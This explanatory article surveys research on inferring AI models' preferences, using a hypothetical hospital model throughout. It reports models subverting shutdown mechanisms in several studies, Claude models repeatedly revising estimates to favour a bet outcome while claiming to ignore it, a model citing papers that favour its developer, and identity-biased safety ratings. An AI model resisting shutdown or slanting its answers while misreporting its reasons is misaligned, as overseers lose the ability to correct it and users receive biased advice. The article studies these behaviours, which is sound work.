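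In one version, the researchers posed as a hospital representative and asked GPT-4o how safe the chatbot was. When GPT-4o had the identity of ChatGPT, its average safety rating on a seven-point scale was 4.77 for a chatbot that ran on GPT and 4.61 for one that ran on Gemini. When it had the identity of Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot an average of 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. The chatbots' descriptions had not changed, so a real difference in safety can't explain the reversal.

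Many of the differences were less than a quarter of a point. They look much larger in the statistics because each model gave nearly the same rating every time, so even a small difference stands out. Across the three decisions, the ratings favoured the option associated with the assigned identity an estimated 65.6% of the time, and instructing models to be neutral lowered this only to 64.9%. A bias of this size could decide between two similar products, but it would rarely put a clearly worse one ahead.

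GPT-4o may rate its own product higher because it mistakenly believes the product is safer, not because it wants its own product to win. In that case, its preference for safety is sound but its judgment is biased. The hospital would get the same bad advice either way. It could reduce the risk by removing the names of the underlying models from the descriptions, which would also show how much the rating depended on them.

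### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also test their own models' preferences. Anthropic's system cards, which are published reports on a model's abilities and risks, include tests in which several Claude models choose between tasks. Wang and colleagues note that these tests cover five features of a task: how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model.

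Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the model's system card, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty as the strongest predictors of choice in all the models tested. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that it can explore on its own. Anthropic is interested in these results partly because satisfying or frustrating a model's preferences might matter to the model's welfare.

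Developers presumably intend models to prefer helpful and harmless tasks, but they may not intend a preference for autonomy. The result is hard to interpret without the size of the correlation, because with 3,600 independent tasks, a correlation of only about 0.03 would be statistically significant. Difficult tasks also tend to be complex and leave more for the model to work out, so a preference for difficulty could look like a preference for agency.

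An auditor could separate the two by offering the model two versions of the same difficult task, one with detailed instructions and one that lets it choose the method. In the hospital, it would be more important to test whether the model exceeds its authority when nobody offers it a choice, for instance by ordering a scan it should have left to a doctor.

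## Telling a bug from a genuine preference

How to fix a bad choice depends on whether a bug or a preference caused it. If a hospital's model discharges a patient because it misread her test result, a clearer record will solve the problem. But a clearer record may not help if the model puts too little weight on catching her disease.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and errors. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair is compatible with that policy if p(R) = π.

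Suppose the hospital's model can either flag a patient or clear her, and it flags her. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | Reward for flagging | Reward for clearing | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Perfectly perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Flags her whatever the rewards |

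These explanations fit equally well but imply completely different things about the model's preferences. The same construction works for a policy that covers thousands of patients. Let R_π give 1 point to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A perfect planner with R_π, a perverse planner with −R_π and a habit with no reward will all reproduce the policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because we can pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and follows the policy.

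Inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous even when the observer knows how the agent decides, but watching the agent in varied environments can reduce that ambiguity. When the observer doesn't know how the agent decides, Armstrong and Mindermann find an ambiguity that remains even if she knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more watching doesn't help. Anyone who tries to serve the agent's unknown reward function therefore takes a large risk. Whatever she does, under some reward function compatible with the agent's behavior, her loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

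Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. A program for any compatible pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
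2. The fixed habit is the policy plus a reward of zero, which takes almost no code. It is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and so are the pairs that use R_π and −R_π.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs. Every sensible explanation therefore has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the agent wants the reverse of what we thought and reliably fails to get it.

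A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which simple operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest number, take little code. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended explanation of human behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. This is a conjecture and may not hold for some machines. If a chess program consists of a short search routine and a reward for winning, the program itself may be the shortest description of its moves. But the habit explanation and the reversed explanation would be about equally short, so we still couldn't identify the right one by its simplicity.

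### Assumptions that break the tie

Observers need a further assumption about what the agent is likely to want or how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't be derived from observation.

The most common assumption is that the agent is rational apart from random error. This excludes both the perverse planner and the fixed habit, but it treats every systematic error as a preference. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that makes this assumption may predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Estimating impatience or limited planning alongside the preferences avoids some of these mistakes, but the observer is still likely to mistake any other systematic error for a preference.

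Another option is to use human judgment. People often agree about one another's mistakes, which suggests that they share the necessary assumptions. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a walk like Alice's, in which she sets out for a cafe but stops for donuts, or one like Beth's, in which she takes a longer route around the donut shop. The participants, who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the cafe, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first walk and avoiding it as the best explanation of the second. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people sometimes change their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. Judgments about people may also be a poor guide to machines. The volunteers who tried to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pacman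 were often wrong.

Looking inside the agent can also help. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one combination of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could inspect her reasoning, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

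This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a neural network's internal activity has no names. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of a brain would not be enough without a rule for reading beliefs and preferences from it.

Auditors usually also know something about how an AI agent was trained. A perverse planner that avoided reward would have done badly in training, which would probably have changed it. But an agent can earn all the available reward while pursuing a different goal.

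### A competent agent with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

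This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, since the agent kept its skills and only its goal was wrong. The reward function was correct, but in the training levels going right always led to the coin, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

A bug could also explain this behaviour, as the agent may have wanted the coin and wrongly expected to find it beside the wall. The researchers let the agent pass through the end wall to test whether it was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The test also bears on the false-belief explanation, because an agent looking for a coin beside the wall should have stopped there or turned back. The agent instead went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times.

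The wall test doesn't rule out a fixed habit of pressing the key that moves the character right. A simple habit is less plausible in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner, although each maze required a different route.

In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues estimated whether an agent was pursuing a goal or following a habit. They compared the probability of the agent's path if it was trying to reach some square, averaged over all possible target squares, with the probability of the same path if it was following a fixed rule, averaged over many rules. When an agent went to the place where its target used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. When an agent had memorised one route and moved at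 random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The method avoids the tie in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming in advance which goals and rules are possible and how agents pursue goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to choose for complex environments, where the calculation also quickly becomes impractical.

Looking inside the CoinRun agent would have misled an auditor. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached it. An auditor who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's preferences would have expected the agent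 to stop there.

The agent collected the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. This may mean it wasn't entirely indifferent, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted the coin. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small advantage like this could come from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where the agent gets stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent find them anywhere. These results support the explanation that the original levels didn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

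Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines.

### Tests that separate the causes

Running more tests lets an auditor replace a sweeping assumption about the agent's rationality with narrower ones, for example that telling the agent the true probabilities will change its beliefs but not its preferences. The theorem still applies, because the agent's responses to the tests are also behaviour.

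Suppose the hospital's model refers a patient to North Clinic, although South Clinic is just as good and could see her sooner. The model may prefer North Clinic, but the auditor should consider other causes.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Repeat the request in new conversations | Most referrals go to South |
| Question format | Reorder the clinics, reword the request, allow "either" | Referrals follow the order or wording |
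| Misunderstanding | Ask what each option would lead to, and correct any mistake | The model gets it wrong, then switches to South |
| False belief | State the true success rates and waiting times | The model switches to South |
| Weak planning | Allow more reasoning, or spell out the later consequences | The model switches to South |
| Rule learned for one context | Offer the same choice in a different setting | The model chooses North only in the original setting |
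| Preference | Make North costlier, or reachable only by new means | The model accepts some extra cost, and finds the new means |

Repetition should come first, because the other tests compare how often the model chooses North before and after a change. If North's share falls from 80% to 60%, the drop is only about 1.4 standard errors with 20 referrals in each condition, but about 3.2 with 100.

A single answer can be misleading. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read an equipment log with seven warnings and had to say whether there were more than five. The researchers measured its preference between "Yes" and "No" before drawing an answer at random from the model's probabilities. The model could strongly favour the truthful answer and still produce the false one. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one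 response in five was false. An auditor who saw only one false response might have accused the model of deception.

### Apparent values that depend on the format

A choice can be repeatable and still depend on how someone asked for it. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied questions with several good answers, such as what to name a child. Models had strong, reproducible preferences, but some appeared or disappeared when the researchers changed how the model had to express its choice.

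In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured similar effects on cultural values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the scale ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys.

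A researcher who used only one format could therefore mistake the format's effect for a cultural difference. But 0.114 is a low threshold, because neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.333 apart. A model would exceed it by moving one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions.

The researchers also tested the models on hiring. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which versions they preferred. When models had to give reasons before rating the letters, their preference between long-term and short-term goals shifted a lot, but their preference between different attitudes to hierarchy barely changed. Ratings also changed when the prompt told the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

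Khan and colleagues think none of these changes should affect the preferences. That is convincing for the order of the answers, but less convincing for the others. Reasoning may help a model identify something relevant in a letter, and a job applicant may reasonably prefer a different letter than a manager would.

They then returned to the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked it to compare 11 countries in pairs, using either a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country or a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. Its answers on the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time.

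Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice created the apparent ranking. That is possible, but a neutral answer can also hide a preference. GPT-4o may have learned that people expect it to value all lives equally, and may choose the neutral answer whenever it is available. An auditor could keep the neutral option and ask the model whether to save 100 people in one country or 110 in the other, then swap the countries. A model that values the lives equally should choose the larger group both times. If it still answers "no preference", it is probably avoiding the question.

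In another experiment, which a researcher published on an online forum, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, such as writing a poem, making a dangerous virus and doing nothing. The models didn't have to carry out the tasks. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that required a choice. The researcher fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to their choices, with doing nothing set to zero.

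Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, so the format didn't determine whether a model rated a task above or below doing nothing. But the size of the ratings differed substantially, in part because both models often declined to choose between two low-rated tasks in free text, which left little data on those tasks. Free text also gave the models room to reason, so the experiment can't show whether the format or the reasoning changed the size of the ratings. Letting the models reason before answering in the fixed format would help separate the two effects.

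The researcher also offered pairs of tasks to do in sequence. The rating of a sequence tended to rise with the sum of its tasks' ratings, as it should if the ratings measure a stable preference. However, Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. It might regard two tasks as too much work, or the longer question might have changed how it chose.

Some of a model's preferences may be genuine even if the format of the choice affects its answers. Wang and colleagues found that 20 models had broadly similar tastes in questions when they had to answer the ones they chose. Models with different position biases would be unlikely to agree so closely by accident. But the models all faced the same kind of forced choice, so the evidence would be stronger if their tastes persisted in a different format.

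### Misunderstandings, false beliefs and poor plans

An agent that misreads its instructions can appear to have an alarming preference. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models working on a task interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

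This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but it doesn't prove that Gemini had misunderstood the original prompt. Critics replied that the original instruction was fairly clear, and that a model might see shutdown as an obstacle to its goal but give way to an explicit order. The new wording made the instruction both clearer and more forceful, so either change could have caused the improvement. To test whether misunderstanding was the cause, an auditor could keep the original instruction and ask the model, before it starts, what it should do if someone tries to shut it down. If it answers correctly and then resists shutdown, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause.

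*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports a much larger set of experiments, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected the results, and models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Its position shouldn't matter much if the models only misunderstood the words, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

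False beliefs are easier to test for because the auditor can often supply the truth. Telling Alice what cards Bob holds would show whether she wants to win. If the hospital's model switches to South Clinic when it learns that both clinics have the same success rate, it probably chose North because it thought patients did better there. If it doesn't switch, the auditor should check that it believed the new information, for example by asking it to estimate each clinic's success rate in a separate conversation. In the diagnosis experiments, supplying the true probabilities also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions, so even a successful correction doesn't prove that only the belief changed.

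More reasoning can correct a poor plan, but it can also introduce new considerations or shift the answer toward what people expect. For a cleaner test, the auditor could remove the need to plan by describing the full course of treatment at each clinic and asking the model to choose. If it now picks South, its earlier choice of North probably came from failing to work out where a referral there would lead.

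### Changing the context and the cost

Some choices follow a rule the agent learned for one kind of situation. The hospital's model may have trained on many children's records, for which North was the right clinic, and may now send every patient there. To test this, the auditor should change the setting while keeping the outcomes the same.

It is hard to tell whether a model's preferences are inconsistent when the questions being compared differ in more than their setting. *Alignment Revisited* compares models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. On average, the probability of following a principle differed by 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But many of the scenarios changed more than the setting. One general question asks whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario,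 the model plays a man called Peter and chooses between two women. A model could truthfully answer that most people care more about looks, then choose the richer woman for Peter, without being inconsistent.

The setting can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In the forum experiment, Haiku refused to choose between two harmful tasks and said that someone had designed them to see whether it would cooperate. An auditor who suspects this should include the same choice in an ordinary piece of work.

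If the model still chooses North Clinic after all these changes, the auditor can lengthen the wait there. A model that prefers North should accept a somewhat longer wait but switch to South once the wait is long enough. It should also look for another way to refer the patient to North if the usual form stops working, as the mouse in the maze found new routes to its corner. A model that ticks the first box out of fixed habit would fail when the form changed.

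An auditor can measure position bias in the same units as the preference by varying the order of the options as well as the waiting time. Suppose the model accepts up to 10 extra days of waiting at North when North is listed first, but none when it is listed second. If the bias is the same size in either order, the model's preference for North is worth 5 days of waiting, and being listed first is worth another 5.

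### Is there always an answer?

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They argue that explanations of a person's behaviour in terms of desires and mistakes depend partly on the explainer's culture and history. If so, two careful auditors could disagree about whether an agent has a bug or a preference, and no further observation of the agent would prove either of them wrong.

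A critic argued online that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would also undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by a set of laws and a starting state. They could instead write the whole history into the laws, and by the same reasoning this would be about as simple as the best genuine explanation. Yet few people conclude that there is no fact about what the laws are. Another participant in the discussion saw a difference between the two cases, and thought it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

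Part of this dispute is easier to settle for machines, because we can change their parts. If a programmer lowers the value a chess program gives its queen, and the program starts to give up its queen more readily, it is reasonable to call those piece values its preferences. The one-line diagnostic tool that flags everyone with a risk above one in eleven has no such part. We can describe its threshold as a preference about errors or as a habit, and nothing inside the tool makes one description more accurate. The CoinRun agent is a harder case, because its critic and its actor favoured different places. The actor's target better predicts what the agent will do now, but the critic's may matter more if training continues.

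The choice between "bug" and "preference" may also leave out a common case, preferences that people construct when someone asks for them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts people's ratings of chatbot answers into four kinds: those with no real attitude behind them, measurement artefacts, genuine preferences, and constructed preferences. In one example of a constructed preference, equivalent noncommittal answers about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54. Both scores are defensible, since one reader may find such an answer balanced and another evasive.

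A language model's ranking of countries could be similar. The model may have no ranking until a question requires one, and the wording may then determine which considerations it uses. An auditor can still find out which wordings produce the ranking and whether any of them will come up when the model is in use. If the hospital's model ranks patients by nationality only when a prompt forces it to choose between two of them, the hospital should worry most about prompts that ask it to decide who gets the last bed.

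## Checking whether an inferred utility function is right

A utility function can reproduce an agent's answers almost perfectly and still predict its behaviour poorly, so the evidence needed depends on what the function is for. A simple test is enough if the hospital only wants to predict how its model will answer more questions of the same kind, but predicting which patient the model will actually give the last bed requires stronger evidence. The checks below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

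| Check | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The function predicts choices left out of the fitting | Random choosing, or a fit that only memorised its data | The choices may depend on the question format |
| Other formats give the same preferences | An artefact of one format | The preferences may appear only in answers to questions |
| The function predicts behaviour in other tasks | A preference confined to questions | A habit or belief may cause the same behaviour |
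| It predicts what happens when the auditor changes something | A coincidental match | The change may have worked in some other way |
| Altering a matching representation inside the model alters its choices | A pattern with no counterpart inside the model | The representation may matter only in some tasks |
| The same method finds an objective that researchers planted in a model | A method that gives convincing wrong answers | Natural preferences may be unlike planted ones |

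### Choices left out of the fitting

Held-out accuracy is the share of choices not used in fitting that the utility function predicts correctly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstone utilities to the answers of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on four lists of outcomes. The lists covered saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and list.

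An agent choosing at random would score about 50%, but that is often too low a standard. On the religion list, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes each saved 1,000 people, and its three lowest-ranked each saved one. A rule that always picked the larger number would therefore predict many of the choices without using how the model regards each religion. Accuracy was highest on this list, at 98.6%, and lowest on the policy list, at 92.1%, which had no numbers of lives to compare. An auditor who wants to know how a model regards different religions should measure accuracy on pairs that save equal numbers of people.

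Randomness in an agent's choices also limits how accurately a utility function can predict them. If an agent picks its preferred option 75% of the time on every pair, no function can be expected to predict more than 75% of its individual answers. A score of 90% would be disappointing, however, for an agent that always gives the same answer to the same question.

To test how the function handles new outcomes, the auditor has to leave whole outcomes out of the fit, not just some of the pairs being compared. The auditor also needs a formula that calculates utility from features of an outcome, such as the number of people saved. If the fit instead gives every outcome its own number, it predicts nothing about an outcome that no question mentioned.

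### Other ways of asking

Held-out questions have the same format as the questions used to fit the utility function, so they can't show whether that format created a preference. GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared when the model could answer "no preference", but the ranking might well have passed a held-out test.

Mazeika and colleagues also let models answer in their own words. They asked, for example, which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the answers are hypothetical. A model that always names the most famous painting would also do well in both formats.

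Gambles can show whether the gap between two fitted utilities measures how strongly a model prefers one outcome, as well as how reliably it chooses that outcome. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, then compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. The same was true when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning.

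A model can have a small average error even if it ignores the odds, because a gamble's expected utility always lies between the utilities of its best and worst prizes. A model that placed every gamble halfway between them would be exactly right for even odds and close for many others. Changing the probability of winning $100 from 10% to 90% would be a harder test, since the gamble's utility should rise by 80% of the difference between the prizes' utilities.

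### Working for a preferred outcome

All this evidence comes from asking models questions. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same seven models would do better work for an outcome they preferred.

1. Pick two outcomes from one list, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third.
2. Give the model a writing task as an entry in a competition, and tell it that a sponsor will fund the preferred outcome if its entry wins. Set the same task in a separate conversation with the other outcome as the prize.
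3. Show both texts to three other language models without revealing the prizes, and ask which text is better. Repeat with the texts in the opposite order.
4. Take the majority verdict, leave out ties, and count how often the text written for the preferred outcome wins.

The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The researchers compared 8,400 pairs of texts. They used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt.

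| Text expected to differ | Text it competed against | Share of wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Written after an appeal for maximum effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Written after "You are a world-class essayist" or similar | Written after "You are a skilled essayist" or similar | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
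| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no prize | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. They had no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort had a clear advantage in 25.

The appeal's success shows that the models could write better and that the judges could recognise better work, so the experiment could have detected an improvement. Both sides of that comparison offered the same prize, funding for care at a children's hospital. When the researchers replaced this prize with one of the model's own preferred outcomes and left out the appeal, the new text won only 48.6% of the time.

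Measurements of the texts match the judges' assessments. The appeal lengthened essays by 17 words on average and incident reports by 66, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by 0.3 and 1.6 words. A preferred outcome also had no effect on the essays when the models could reason before writing. The models wrote worse when winning would do harm, which suggests that they noticed what the competition would fund.

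### What the null result shows

The result is strong evidence against a large effect on the quality of these models' writing. At the top of the confidence interval, a preferred outcome would win 53.6% of the time. That is 3.6 points above an even split, less than a seventh of the appeal's advantage. The judges also called more than half of the main pairs a tie, so a small improvement would rarely change their verdict.

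There are a few hints of a small effect. Grant abstracts for preferred outcomes won 53.8% of the time and were 4.7 words longer, about a third of the increase from the appeal. The difference in length was no longer significant after correcting for the number of features Zhou and Ackerman tested. They also divided the pairs into ten groups by the size of the utility gap. Preferred outcomes did best in the group with the largest gaps, winning 57.3% of the time, nearly three standard errors above 50%. But the win rate didn't rise steadily across the groups, and one group out of ten may stand out by chance. Repeating the experiment with only the largest gaps would help determine whether the effect is real.

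A low-ranked outcome may still be worth working for. Utility has no natural zero, so a low rank doesn't mean that the model would rather the outcome didn't happen. Saving one person ranks far below saving 1,000, but both are reasons to write a good essay. Zhou and Ackerman partly answer this objection by comparing prizes with no prize. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the writing. Either the models don't adjust their effort to what is at stake, or they didn't take the prize seriously.

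The prompts may have encouraged the models to ignore the prize. After describing the prize and the task, most of the prompts included an instruction to concentrate only on the task's subject. The appeal for effort came after this instruction, at the end, which may account for some of its advantage, though the harmful prizes had an effect from the same position as the preferred ones. A model may also have learned to do equally good work whatever the prize is. Most users would want that, and such a model could still have strong preferences when it had to choose between outcomes.

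Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for preferences that appear only in forced choices, but an agent can act on a preference without working harder. A hospital's model could write equally good notes about every patient and still give the last bed to the patient it prefers. The judges compared only quality, so they could easily have missed a preference that changed the content of the model's writing but not its quality. The researchers also tested no frontier models, because of the cost.

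### Preferences that did affect behaviour

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments in which models' apparent values changed their answers. In one, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend that commits them to donating to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers swapped the causes in half the prompts. They set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate favoring the good cause half the time.

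Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on that side of the bet's threshold about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. Claude models often revised an estimate repeatedly until it crossed the threshold, while claiming to ignore the bet. The bias may have little to do with charity, because it was at or near its highest when the only stake was whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

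This experiment shows that consequences can matter to a model, but it doesn't validate a fitted utility function, because the researchers inferred the values from the same biased answers. Two of their other experiments measured preferences separately. In the first, models rated 100 leisure activities, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user asked them to pick at random between two of the activities for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The ratings may partly reflect what the model thinks would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues asked for separate ratings of this and found that the model's own preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the other explanation.

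The second experiment measured effort more directly. The researchers told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before stopping. They also asked each model how much it would like a $10 donation to each recipient. Models tried more times when they said they would like the donation more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

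With only about 15 recipients per model, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the evidence is clear only for Claude. Persistence may also reflect caution, because a model that finds a recipient suspicious might stop early and check with the user even if it has no preference about who gets the money. The analysis excluded outright refusals but not this milder hesitation.

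If the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the essay experiment. Here the donation was the task itself and each new attempt seemed to have a chance of making it happen, whereas the essay prize was incidental to the task and depended on the judges. Trying again is also an obvious way to make a payment succeed, while a model that wants to win a competition has to work out how to write better.

Preferences can also affect the content of a model's work. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes the dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking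 of leaving Anthropic. Both lists of papers could be well written, so a judge of quality might see nothing wrong.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An auditor of the hospital's model should therefore check its recommendations and refusals first, because a preference is more likely to show there than in the quality of its notes.

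### From questionnaires to games

Abels and colleagues fitted a model of preferences and decision errors to language models' choices in three games about cooperation. To test transfer, they gave the same language models 15 questionnaire-style tasks, most of them established tools for studying people. For example, a language model might divide money between itself and someone else, or choose between money and cancelling permits to emit carbon dioxide. They fitted the same utility function to both sets of choices, so they could compare the weights directly.

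When the models had no instructions about what to value, their weights on the questionnaires were very different from their weights in the games. On the questionnaires, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally, which corresponds to an altruism parameter of about 0.5. In the games, the parameter was close to 0. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games.

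These estimates imply different behaviour in the earlier public goods game, where contributing in the last round was worthwhile only if the altruism parameter was above about 0.43. A model with the questionnaire's value of 0.5 should contribute all its tokens in that round, and one with a value near 0 should contribute none.

Abels and colleagues compared the questionnaire's predictions with the models' choices in the last round, when no later rounds remained to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted. Poor planning can't explain this gap, but the questionnaires and games also differ in wording and complexity, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences changed the models' choices.

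Transfer between games worked better. For the profiles with instructed priorities, the researchers took the preferences and decision parameters from one game and used them, unadjusted, to predict choices in another. As a benchmark, they calculated what an agent with exactly those priorities would do if it planned perfectly. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen move at least as accurately as the benchmark, even though the benchmark was based on the instructions themselves. The exceptions were predictions of the common-pool game for Qwen and predictions of the public goods game from the common-pool game for Muse.

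Part of this success comes from also transferring the decision parameters. If a model tends to repeat its last move in every game, knowing this will improve predictions even if the estimated preferences are wrong. The games also have very similar formats. Predicting individual moves didn't always mean predicting their results. For all three models, parameters from the common-pool game predicted earnings and environmental effects in the public goods game less accurately than the benchmark did.

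The collective-risk game was the best source, since preferences fitted to it predicted choices in the other two games better than those games predicted each other's. Abels and colleagues suggest that it shares features with both. An auditor should therefore fit preferences in a task as close as possible to the model's real work. For the hospital, choices about simulated patients would be a better source than a general questionnaire about the value of health.

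### Predicting the effect of a change

An inferred utility function can transfer successfully and still be wrong. Suppose an auditor infers from the hospital model's answers that it treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. In deployment, the model flags everyone whose risk is above about 9%, as the function predicts. But a model that had simply learned to flag people above that threshold would behave identically.

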